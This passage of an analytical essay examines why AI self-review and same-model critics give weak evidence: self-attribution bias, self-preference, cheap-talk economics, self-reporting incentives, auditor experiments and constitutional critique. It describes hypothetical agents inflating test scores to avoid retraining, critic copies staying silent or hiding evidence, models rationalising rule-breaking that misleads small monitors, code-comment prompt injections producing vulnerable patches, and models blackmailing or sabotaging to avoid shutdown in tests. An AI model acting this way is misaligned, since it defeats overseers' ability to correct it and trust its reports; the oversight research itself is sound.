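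The effect was much smaller for errors the models had made themselves. When Tsui showed models their own natural errors as if a user had written them, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or they may have missed them both in their own output and in a user's message. Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so the results for "Wait" don't show how often the word would make a model abandon a right answer. Zhang's experiments with other prompts suggest this could happen often.

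In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues took a wrong claim from an AI agent's chain of thought and showed it to the agent again, word for word, as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in its stored memory. They then asked the agent to audit its work and counted how often it named and rejected the claim. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the most effective of these three presentations raised that rate by a statistically significant 23 to 93 percentage points. For example, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the wrong claims in its own arithmetic, but rejected 87% of them when they appeared as stored memory.

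Relabelling did more to expose errors than to improve the final answers. The agents often reached the right answer anyway, without mentioning that an earlier step was wrong. Silent correction is good enough for a user who wants only the answer, but an overseer can't learn from it how often the agent errs. Relabelling also repeated the claim as a separate item. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this on one model and found that just setting the claim apart with brackets or tags produced part of the gain, and the label produced the rest.

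### Self-attribution bias

A model can also misjudge an action because of where the action appears. Models showed leniency toward actions in their own earlier turns, a tendency Khullar and colleagues call self-attribution bias. The models' AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for separating good code patches from bad ones ranged from 0.99 down to 0.89.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes its tests gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen patch that fails, with ties counting as half. The ratings put about 1 in 100 such pairs in the wrong order at an AUROC of 0.99, and about 11 in 100 at 0.89. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate or the developer's approval threshold. The threshold still matters a great deal in practice, because the bias mostly raises the ratings of failing patches. A threshold that blocks nearly all failing patches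 in a fresh conversation will let more of them through when the model rates its own recent work.

The leniency largely disappeared when a model judged another model's patches in the same conversation format, so the format can't account for the whole effect. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers in some way, but leave the mechanism to future research.

The most worrying result concerned security. The researchers hid instructions in the comments of existing code, disguised as notes from its maintainers. The instructions asked for unsafe practices, such as building database queries in a way that lets an attacker insert commands. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, so every patch contained a vulnerability, and then asked the model whether to approve its patch. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch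 presented as its own work as one presented in a fresh conversation. The size of the bias varied across the ten models and the tasks, and some combinations showed none.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated a patch, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

Moving the action into a new conversation does correct the bias. Anthropic's guide recommends the same arrangement for code, with a reviewer that sees the change and the criteria but not the reasoning behind the change. Developers may still prefer to ask a follow-up question in the original conversation, because it is simpler to set up and can reuse earlier computation. Confessions are requests of this kind, so the bias could affect them too. A new conversation removes a known source of leniency with little extra effort or computation, though Song's experiment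 with planted defects showed that it doesn't guarantee a good review.

### Self-preference in model judges

A fresh conversation would help less if models favoured their own writing wherever they found it. This tendency, called self-preference, differs from self-attribution bias because the judge compares its own text with someone else's instead of rating one text in two positions. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) describe it as a model scoring its own outputs above others' when human annotators consider them equally good. They also investigated whether models favour their own texts because they recognise them.

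Much of the evidence for self-preference turned out to have a simpler explanation. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, so it will sometimes vote for its own wrong answer, just as it might vote for another model's. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions that the judge had answered worse than a rival model and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer. They then replaced that answer with one from a third model that had also done worse than the rival, and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

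The control, a comparison with other models' wrong answers, is needed to tell whether a model favors its own. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers a 31% chance of winning, which could be mistaken for bias without the control. It gave other models' wrong answers about 36%, so it showed no bias toward its own. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a 65% chance and other models' wrong answers about 42%, a bias of about 23 percentage points.

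Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to 37,448 comparisons from earlier research designs. Only 51% of the initial findings stayed statistically significant, and on average only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The bias reversed on the two sets of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points more likely to vote for another model's inferior summary than for their own. GPT-5 judged the quality of the summaries, and its judgments may contain errors.

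Some self-preference remained after the correction, and it tended to be greater in larger models. Qwen2.5 72B kept a bias of 19 points on the general-knowledge test and 10 points on a coding test. The tests had only 50 and 45 questions, respectively, because strong models make few mistakes to study. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting reduced the bias for some models and increased it for others. A developer who uses a strong model to judge its own work still has reason to check for self-preference, but should compare the result with how the model judges other models' mistakes.

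### Leniency without a hidden aim

These failures are poor evidence that a model is protecting itself. Khullar and colleagues moved a patch from one turn to another, which didn't change what the model stood to gain from the verdict. The resulting leniency is therefore an honest error under the counterfactual definition of motivated error, even though it favours the model. Telling the model outright that it had written the patch didn't produce similar leniency, although it should have if the model protects its own work whenever the conversation reveals who wrote it.

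Khullar and colleagues point out that a lenient self-monitor resembles one colluding with the agent it monitors. A developer who finds leniency therefore can't conclude that the model is scheming, and the monitor may still be lenient even if scheming has been ruled out. The same caution applies to the blind spot, which Tsui traced to ordinary training examples, and to self-preference, most of which disappeared once the researchers accounted for poor judging.

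A test result repairs self-review by giving the reviewer new information, while a fresh conversation, the word "Wait" and training on corrections make the reviewer more likely to use information it already has. These repairs all work because the reviewer reports the faults it detects, and nothing in these experiments gave it a reason not to. So neither the repairs nor the remaining failures show how self-review would treat a motivated error. The case against relying on self-review for motivated errors has to rest on what a reviewer does when it detects a fault that it would benefit from leaving alone.

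## Why a critic that shares the author's aims gives weak evidence

Suppose a coding agent has inflated a test score because a low score would lead its developer to retrain it. The developer asks another copy of the same model to look for misconduct in the work, and the copy reports none. That report is reassuring only if the copy would have been less likely to write it had the score been inflated. The argument that it would have been about as likely either way has four premises:

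1. The error serves an end. Here, the inflated score helps the model avoid retraining.
2. The critic has the same end.
3. The critic can tell that a truthful critique would harm that end.
4. Nothing else the critic expects to follow from a truthful critique outweighs the harm.

If all four hold, a critic that acts on its aims will pass the work whether or not it contains the error. A more capable critic doesn't help, because it finds more errors but is also better at working out which ones to leave unmentioned.

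### The argument in numbers

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 100 contain a motivated error, so the probability of one before any review is 10%. An honest critic misses 40 of the 100 and passes 882 (98%) of the other 900. Of the 922 answers it passes, 40 contain a motivated error, so its clean report lowers the probability to 4.3%. A critic that shares the author's aim stays silent about 95 of the 100 and passes the same 882 others. Of the 977 answers it passes, 95 contain a motivated error, so its clean report lowers the probability only to 9.7%.

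A complaint from the same critic is stronger evidence than its silence. The critic complains about 5% of the bad answers and 2% of the others, so a complaint has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and raises the probability that an answer is bad from 10% to 22%. Silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 divided by 0.98, or 0.97, which barely lowers that probability. The table shows how both complaints and silence become weaker evidence as the critic passes more of the motivated errors.

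| Motivated errors the critic passes | Probability of error after a clean report | Likelihood ratio of a complaint | Probability of error after a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.3% | 30 | 77% |
| 60% | 6.4% | 20 | 69% |
| 80% | 8.3% | 10 | 53% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 2.5 | 22% |
| 98% | 10% | 1 | 10% |

The ratio of 2.5 may be too low, because it was calculated using an honest critic's false alarm rate. A critic protecting an aim has little reason to accuse the author of something it didn't do. If its false alarms fell from 2% to 0.2%, the ratio would be 25, and a complaint would raise the probability to 74%. This higher ratio applies only to complaints about the motivated error itself. A critic could also list harmless faults to look diligent, and those complaints would not be evidence of the fault it left out.

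Repeating the review is a poor remedy. Even if the reviews were independent, it would take about 29 clean reports from the silent critic to lower the probability as much as one clean report from the honest critic would. Reviews by the same model are unlikely to be independent, because whatever kept the model silent the first time will probably keep it silent again.

A developer could trust a clean report too much by estimating the critic's miss rate from planted errors that the critic has no stake in. For example, if the critic caught 60% of those, the developer would conclude that a clean report on real work means a 4.3% chance of a motivated error when the true figure is 9.7%.

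The other mistake is to count confidence in the model twice. A developer's confidence that the model is well aligned is a good reason to set the initial probability of a motivated error at 10% instead of 30%, say, but it is not a further reason to believe the critic. The weight of a clean report depends partly on how likely the critic is to give one if the answer does contain a motivated error. In that case the model has an aim that could produce the error, and a critic running on the same weights probably has that aim too.

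### What an interested adviser can communicate

Economists call a message cheap talk if the payoffs depend on the facts and on what the recipient does, but not on the message itself (Sobel, 2007, in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*). A written critique is close to this, because a model can write "no problems found" as easily as a list of faults.

The founding analysis is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An adviser knows a quantity that a recipient doesn't, and the recipient chooses an action that affects them both. Their preferences about that action differ somewhat. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the adviser reveals only which of several ranges the quantity lies in. Under some further assumptions, the recipient does better when their preferences are more alike, because the adviser reveals more information. In a corrigendum,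 Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

In an MIT lecture also called *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) works through the standard textbook example of this result. Let the quality of a piece of work be *q*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer chooses a level of trust *t* and loses (*q* − *t*)². The critic loses (*q* + *b* − *t*)², so it wants the developer's trust to exceed the quality by *b*.

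Suppose *b* is 0.1. If the developer took the critic's exact figures at face value, the critic would do better by adding 0.1 to each, so those figures aren't credible. But the critic can credibly report whether the quality is above or below 0.3. The developer responds to "below" with trust of 0.15 and to "above" with trust of 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the quality is 0.3, the critic would like trust of 0.4, which is equally far from both. At lower quality it prefers 0.15 and at higher quality 0.65, so it has no reason to lie.

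In general, the dividing line is at ½ − 2*b*. A larger bias pushes it toward zero, and once *b* reaches ¼, the critic can't credibly communicate anything.

The four premises describe a more extreme conflict, in which the critic gains from approval regardless of the work's quality. Wolitzky lists this among the cases where every equilibrium is uninformative. If one message made approval more likely than the others did, the critic would always send it, and the developer would learn to ignore it. The likelihood ratio of 0.97 is slightly more informative than the ratio of 1 this theory predicts, because the example assumes the critic is occasionally candid.

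An adviser with a stake in the outcome can sometimes credibly say which of two options is better. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The seller can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. A model that wants one of its drafts accepted might likewise truthfully say which draft is better, even though its verdict on either alone would be uninformative. But this works only because the seller doesn't care which good the buyer takes, and Wolitzky warns that equilibria of this kind may not survive small changes in the sender's preferences. If one draft contains a motivated error, the model does care which draft the developer accepts.

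### Whether the critic has the author's aim

The critic may have a different aim from the author even if both run on the same weights. A language model can write as many different characters, and one instructed to act as a sceptical auditor may not share the author's aim. The experiment by Migliarini and colleagues offers some support, because the bias they measured followed the role that the prompt assigned. A bias of that kind would disappear in a critic with a different role.

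This objection holds for biases that depend on the model's role, but not for an aim that training has built into the weights and that the model pursues in any role, such as getting a particular piece of code into a release. The developer can't find out which it faces by asking the model in its auditor role, because a model with a persistent aim could convincingly play an honest auditor.

A critic might also care only about its present task. If training rewarded it for accurate critiques, it would gain nothing by covering for an author whose work is finished, and would report the author's errors in order to score well. This is probably the most useful of the objections for a developer, since it suggests rewarding the critic for something other than the author's success. However, the objection relies on the reward tracking accuracy. If the grader can't recognise a fault that the critic leaves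 out, the critic can score just as well by staying silent. If the grader prefers agreeable reviews, the critic has its own motive to be lenient.

Sometimes a model's error doesn't serve any goal. A model that learned in training to give itself full marks may have picked up only a habit of writing high grades. It might list its faults freely if asked for them instead of a grade. But the habit could just as well extend to critiques, so the developer would have to test each model.

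### Whether the critic recognises the error

If a critic finds a motivated error but doesn't realise that reporting it would work against its aims, it will probably report the error like any other mistake. Developers can make this more likely by hiding the stakes. For example, they could replace "pass" and "fail" with arbitrary labels before asking the critic to check a set of test results, so that it can't tell which mistakes favour the model. This suits narrow tasks such as reading figures, but works less well when the content reveals the stakes, as it would in a report about the model's own safety.

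A critic can also stay silent because it missed the error, without considering its own interests. Even a critic influenced by its interests doesn't have to work out how a truthful critique would harm them. If models rationalise as the people in Kunda's review did, the reasoning that convinced the author could also convince the critic, which would then sincerely report that it had found nothing.

If the critic doesn't understand the consequences of its critique, self-review improves only for errors the critic can still see. This ignorance probably also becomes a weaker protection as models become more capable, because they get better at inferring what a developer will do with a review.

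### Whether honesty pays

The remaining way out is to make a truthful critique worth more to the critic than the error is. Legal systems do this with offenders. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, explain when it works. An authority examines people with probability *p*, and anyone it finds to have committed an offence pays a sanction *s*. Someone who admits the offence first pays a smaller sanction *r* and avoids the examination. An offender who cares only about the average cost will admit the offence if

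*r* ≤ *p* × *s*.

If the authority examines one person in five and the fine is $1,000, staying silent costs an offender $200 on average. Offenders will report themselves if the reduced fine for doing so is no more than $200. At $200, the same people commit the offence as before, because it costs them the same on average, but the authority saves money by examining only those who report nothing. If examinations miss an offence 40% of the time, staying silent costs only $120 on average, so the reduced fine can be no more than $120.

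Self-reporting therefore depends on detection by someone else. With no outside detection, *p* is zero and an offender won't admit anything that would leave them worse off. When offences differ in seriousness, the optimal scheme in Kaplow and Shavell's model is to examine people most often when they report nothing and never when they admit the worst offence.

A successful system of checks can also look like a waste of money in the model, because when all offenders report themselves, only innocent people are left to examine and the examinations find nothing. If an authority cancelled the examinations for that reason, offenders would lose their reason to come forward. A developer could make the same mistake by cancelling spot checks because they rarely find anything that an AI model failed to admit.

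Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why offenders stay silent in practice. The reduction in the sanction may be too small, or offenders may underestimate the risk of detection or not know that they have done anything wrong. Others know from their circumstances that detection is unlikely. This last reason matters a great deal for AI. If a model can tell which tasks the developer is able to check, a reduced sanction gives it no reason to admit anything on the others, even if the average rate of detection is high.

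Admission is also harder to reward when the model wants to keep its present goals. A court can offer a lighter sentence for a confession, but a developer that learns of misalignment will want to correct it however it found out. If admission and detection both lead to the same retraining, then *r* equals *s*, and admitting the error is worthwhile only if the model is certain to be caught. The developer could promise to respond more gently to an admission, but the model would have to believe the promise, and to keep it the developer might have to continue using a model it knows is misaligned.

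An adviser can have reasons to tell the truth besides fear of being caught. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds a direct cost of lying to the model of an adviser with a stake in the decision. Chung and Harbaugh tested biased recommendations on human subjects and found that most showed a limited aversion to lying. Telling the decision maker about the adviser's incentives could improve communication but would not ensure unbiased advice.

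Training that rewards a model for admitting faults may give it a similar aversion to hiding them, possibly a much stronger one. That aversion could be enough to make the model report an error that helps its aims a little, but not one that helps them a lot. It is also easier to stay silent about a fault than to deny it. A reluctant critic has some room to interpret the statement "I found no serious problems", but almost none when asked "Did you edit the test file?", so developers should be able to make better use of the aversion by asking specific questions.

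Developers can also ask for critiques they can check without trusting the critic. Sobel contrasts cheap talk with verifiable information, where the facts limit what the sender can say. For example, a critic that reports a bug can attach an input that crashes the program, and anyone can run it. A critic usually can't offer comparable proof that work contains no motivated error, which is another reason complaints deserve more weight than clean reports.

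### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much reviewers' incentives can change their reports. Gujarat requires plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports high pollution risks losing the client. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, which suggests that auditors often didn't take all the readings they reported.

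Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, called backchecks. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

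Near the end of the second year, the researchers also backchecked a sample of plants under the old arrangement, without warning the auditors. For particulate air pollution, auditors at these plants had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the backchecks found 59%. The auditors had reported 73% of readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but the backchecks found only 19% in that range.

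These figures allow only a rough comparison with the silent critic, because pollution can change between an audit and a backcheck. Even if every reading the auditors reported as too high really was too high, they passed 52 of every 59 violations, or 88%. A clean report would then have lowered the probability of a violation only from 59% to 56%.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, which comes close to a stake reversal. These firms reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had changed the incentives, so the improvement can't be explained by more honest firms joining the scheme.

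The new arrangement did not end false reporting. Auditors still placed 39% of their particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks. Some of the original bias may have come from auditors saving effort rather than pleasing clients. The backchecks found more very low readings than the audits did, and an auditor who wanted only to flatter the plant would have had no reason to leave those out. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

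The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depended on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, backchecks alone would leave auditors with a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution did jump at the treated plants when accuracy pay began, and auditors who had recently been backchecked also reported more accurately at plants under the old arrangement. Neither comparison was randomised, but both fit the theory that outside detection makes honest reporting worthwhile. Plants under the new arrangement also responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

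AI developers can adopt some of these measures easily. They can choose the critic themselves, recheck a random sample of its reviews by other means and reward it for agreeing with the results. But the auditors' conflict of interest came from a contract that the researchers could rewrite. If a critic's conflict comes from its weights, the developer has no equivalent of paying it from a different fund, and would need to use a different critic or train this one differently.

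### Copies that review one another

Several critics might report an error honestly even if each would prefer to hide it. Wolitzky describes how a recipient can get the truth from two advisers who both know it. If their reports agree, the recipient acts on them. If they differ, the recipient takes an action that both advisers dislike, such as scrapping the work, so an adviser who expects the other to tell the truth loses by lying. Wolitzky doesn't consider it especially realistic that such an action exists, but the example shows that adding a second biased adviser can help in principle.

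This scheme assumes that a liar will lie alone, so it is unreliable when the reports come from copies of one model. Two copies given similar instructions tend to reason alike, so each can expect the other to tell the same lie. Their reports would then agree, and the developer would act on them. Giving the copies different information or separate rewards would make it harder for them to match their lies, but a copy that shares the author's aim still has no reason to expose it.

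When the critic and the author are copies of the same model, they share an aim if it concerns an outcome in the world, such as keeping a certain feature in the product. If each copy instead aims for a high grade for itself, the critic may readily criticise the author's work.

Teams of AI agents provide some evidence about how agents critique each other, but not about critics with hidden aims. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a budget too small to meet it, so the agents had to choose which to follow. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model.

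The teams' programs caught fewer cases, by about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but by only 5 points or less for two less capable models. The researchers then had an assigned partner, the other coders or the manager review each coder's work, and coders couldn't finish a task until the reviewer approved it. None of these reviews reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system.

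Making one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole system's safety and allowed to change any file, worked better, raising the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points over the ordinary team across the five models. Adding a written safety specification brought the average gain to 32 points, compared with 24 for replacing the team with a single agent. The lead's effect varied across models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, a lead alone made almost no difference on average, while a lead with a specification recovered about two thirds of the gap.

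Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or to try to fix a harm they noticed. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task. The researchers observed these behaviours instead of assigning them, so the percentages don't show that the behaviours caused the gap.

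None of the agents had an adversarial role or a conflicting goal, so the results show that mutual critique can fail without any shared motive for silence, not that copies protect one another. A single model can likewise be lenient toward its own work without a hidden aim. A developer who finds that a team's reviewers miss serious problems should therefore try giving one of them clear responsibility before suspecting collusion.

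That remedy won't work if the reviewers share an aim that the error serves. Making a safety lead clearly responsible wouldn't help if it ran on the same misaligned weights, because staying silent would still serve its aim. The lead could also hide the evidence, since it has permission to change any file. Even a marked improvement after the lead was appointed wouldn't show that the motivated error was gone, because the lead might fix every ordinary fault and leave that one. The developer needs to check some of the lead's approvals against evidence that the lead can't alter, as the engineers in Gujarat did when they repeated the auditors' readings.

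## Constitutional critique when the model has a stake in the reading

A model with a stake in the outcome of its own critique has less room to be lenient if it must apply fixed rules. Constitutional critique gives it written principles, but the model still decides what each principle means and whether it covers the case. When one reading of a principle would benefit the model, it can favor itself by choosing that reading.

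### How constitutional training works

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a model to refuse harmful requests without paying people to label harmful answers. They began with a model that human ratings had trained only to be helpful, so it would often help with harmful requests too. The training then went as follows:

1. The model answers a prompt written to provoke harmful advice, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi.
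2. A script asks the model to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and the model writes a critique.
3. The script asks for a rewrite that removes the harmful content. The model goes through four rounds of critique and revision, each using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
4. The researchers train a fresh pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.
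5. The resulting model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model picks the better one according to a principle.
6. About 183,000 of these choices, together with 135,000 human judgments of helpfulness, train a reward model, which then supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

People who compared the finished models rated this model as less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, although they were instructed to prefer explained refusals to evasive ones. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and that large models did about as well when they revised their answers without writing a critique first. A good revision is therefore weak evidence that the critique before it correctly described the fault. This matters to an overseer who wants to know what the model got wrong, and the researchers kept the critiques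 partly for transparency.

Bai and colleagues also stated that using AI to supervise AI requires a supervisor that keeps pace with the other model's abilities and remains aligned with the developers' goals. The second requirement rules out a critic that shares the aims of the misaligned model it reviews.

Developers now build written principles into training more thoroughly. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) used a small-scale version of the current approach. The researchers first trained a model on synthetic documents that described its constitution in various settings. Next they had a model answer questions with the constitution in its prompt, then trained on those answers with the constitution removed, so that the model learned to behave as if the text were still there. Finally, a judge model checked each answer against the constitution and supplied the reward.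 Language models interpret the principles at every stage of training, and the finished model interprets them again in use.

Some principles leave a lot open to interpretation. One of the 16 in the original experiment is to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Two honest readers could disagree about which answer that is, and a model with a stake in the choice can pick whichever defensible answer suits it without stating anything false. Kunda's subjects needed to justify the conclusion they wanted, and a vague principle makes a justification easier to find.

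### Principles cited in support of the opposite behaviour

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* tests what a model does with principles that contradict its training. Howe and Carroll used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, in five settings. One rewarded compliance with harmful requests. The others involved everyday choices, either between a guaranteed middling outcome and a gamble or between a benefit now and a larger one later. A separate model was trained to favour each side of each choice. The model wrote 16 answers to every training question, and the algorithm reinforced the highest-scoring answer and discouraged the lowest. Training did not directly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning.

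They then gave each model about 60 new questions and a constitution that required the opposite of what it had learned. The longer a model had trained, the less often it followed the constitution and the more it distorted the principles in its reasoning to support its trained choice. In one pair of cases, a model trained to pick the guaranteed option received a constitution that required taking risks, and a model trained to gamble received one that required playing safe. Both models justified the option that their training had rewarded.

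This pair works like a stake reversal carried out in training. When the researchers reversed the reward, the misreading reversed too, so neither a general tendency toward caution nor confusion about one of the texts can explain both cases. The errors count as motivated under the counterfactual definition, although the models had a stake only during training.

The misreadings were often narrow and legalistic. A model was asked how to buy illegal drugs without getting caught. After one round of training, it called the request harmful and planned to discuss the dangers of drug use. After four rounds, it reasoned that the request didn't directly violate the harmlessness principle because the request didn't explicitly promote hate or harm towards any person or group. It then planned an overview of dealers and online marketplaces.

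The prompt for the everyday choices invited some of this by asking the model to say which option it preferred and then explain how each principle supported that choice. Howe and Carroll also tried prompts that told the model to follow the constitution rigorously. Compliance was higher on average, but in most settings it still declined over training, while motivated reasoning increased.

Training had also rewarded the model that Bai and colleagues started with for being helpful, even to people with harmful requests, yet it criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers when asked. One likely reason is that Bai and colleagues asked the model to identify ways in which the answer was harmful, which presupposes a fault, whereas Howe and Carroll's prompt presupposed that the model's choice was defensible. A developer will probably learn more by asking for the strongest case that an answer breaks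 a rule than by asking whether the answer complies. This also produces more false alarms, which may be why so many of the early critiques were overstated.

### How the reasoning misled a judge

Howe and Carroll had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, rate the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). To check the ratings, one of them scored 50 examples from a single setting by hand. The two scores matched exactly in 27 cases and came within one point of each other in 46. When ratings of 3 or more counted as motivated, Cohen's kappa was 0.80. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

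κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 0 means two raters agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. The researchers had first tried Llama 3 8B itself as the judge but disagreed with a large proportion of its verdicts.

They also gave Llama 3 8B, without the extra training, the simpler job of deciding whether an answer followed the constitution. This monitor judged each answer once with the trained model's reasoning and once without it. As training progressed, the monitor approved more and more answers when it saw the reasoning that it had correctly marked as violations when it saw the answers alone. The monitor hadn't been rewarded for the violations, so a shared aim can't explain the approvals, and the trained model's reasoning was enough to mislead it.

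A stronger monitor largely solved the problem in these experiments. The reasoning misled Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on at most 2 of 60 answers, however long the model under review had trained. But developers often use small models as monitors to save time and money, and a small monitor misled by the reasoning is unlikely to refer the case to a larger one.

These counts include only the answers on which the reasoning made the monitor less accurate. They leave out any on which it helped the monitor spot a violation, so they don't show that the monitor would do better overall without it. Seeing the reasoning can help. Khursheed and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for cheating by their constitution-trained models, and on one set of coding tasks it missed more cheating when it couldn't see the reasoning.

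Howe and Carroll's experiments are limited in other ways. Llama 3 8B is a weak model by today's standards, the tasks were simple, and each experiment ran only once. Developers are also unlikely to train only on data that conflicts with the constitution. There is no sign that the models were carrying out a hidden plan, and their reasoning may even have accurately recorded how they reached their answers. It misled the monitor because the reasoning itself was biased toward the trained answer, so training a model to report its reasoning faithfully wouldn't fix the problem.

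### Misunderstanding or motive

A model that bends a rule to excuse its conduct may have misunderstood the rule. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li et al., 2026) compared models trained on bare rules with models trained on the same rules plus the values behind them. According to Khursheed and colleagues, the paper found that explaining the values reduced "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify breaking them. The result doesn't show whether the models had misunderstood the rules, because an explanation could either clear up a misunderstanding or make a model more inclined to follow a rule it already understood.

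The experiments by Khursheed and colleagues are more informative because they changed which reading of the rule was rewarded without changing the rule itself. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on a constitution with five rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. The trained models refused harmful requests, even ones rewritten as maths problems. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward answers to the rewritten requests, while still penalising answers to the same requests in plain words.

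After 60 steps of this training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of the rewritten requests, compared with 60% for the constitution-trained models. By 120 steps, the constitution-trained models had roughly caught up. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued in their reasoning that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. One model dismissed a shiv, an improvised knife, as "just a small weapon". Given a request about using stolen credit card details, one model narrowed the rule by reasoning that the crime was non-lethal and so didn't count as harm. Another misdescribed the facts by reasoning that the user only wanted an analysis.

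Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for this. The models had applied the rule correctly before the reward changed, and the rule's text stated that a harmful request stays harmful however it is phrased. Putting the constitution back in the prompt, or starting the models' reasoning with a reminder of it, didn't bring the rate of harmful answers close to its earlier level. Even if the new training changed how the models interpreted the rule, that change followed the reward, which is enough to make the error motivated under the counterfactual definition.

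The difference between 92% and 34% doesn't mean the constitution made the models less honest. A model that has learned a rule has a reason to justify breaking it, whereas the original model often treated a harmful request as an ordinary maths problem and offered no justification. Khursheed and colleagues point out that a monitor could watch for these justifications and catch a model that is learning to break its rules.

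The rule against harm provided little protection of its own. A model trained on a constitution without that rule learned to give harmful answers about as slowly as the models trained with it. Using the constitution itself as the reward on some of the other prompts slowed the models further, but they still reached 65% after 120 steps. Explaining the rules also made little difference. Models trained on bare rules, on rules justified only by the constitution's authority and on rules derived from loyalty to America were about equally harmful and rationalised about equally often.

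That last result appears to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding, but they didn't reward their models for breaking the rules. Explanations may help a model that would otherwise get a rule wrong, but do much less for one that is rewarded in training for getting it wrong. The evidence for this is limited, since Khursheed and colleagues trained one small model once on each constitution, and loyalty to America is an odd basis for a rule against helping criminals.

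### Training on reasons

The best evidence in favour of written principles comes from training that doesn't oppose them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI in a similar situation behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also had the AI reason openly about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

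In another set of training examples, a user faced the ethical dilemma and the model gave advice in line with Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Training on this set cut misbehaviour to about 1%. This matched the best result from examples that resembled the tests, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on a broader automated audit. Giving advice is quite unlike being tempted to blackmail an engineer, so the model had evidently learned something more general than how to pass the tests.

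Constitutional critique produced most of that improvement. In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude reviewed each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

The reviewer had little to gain from a lenient reading here, because the dilemmas belonged to users. Kutasov and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer over the more capable Claude Opus 4, which was more prone to the misconduct they were trying to remove. Selecting training examples with the reward model then in use gave worse results than selecting them with a judge model told exactly what to look for. They suspect that the reward model, like Claude at the time, was a poor judge of how an AI should behave in such situations.

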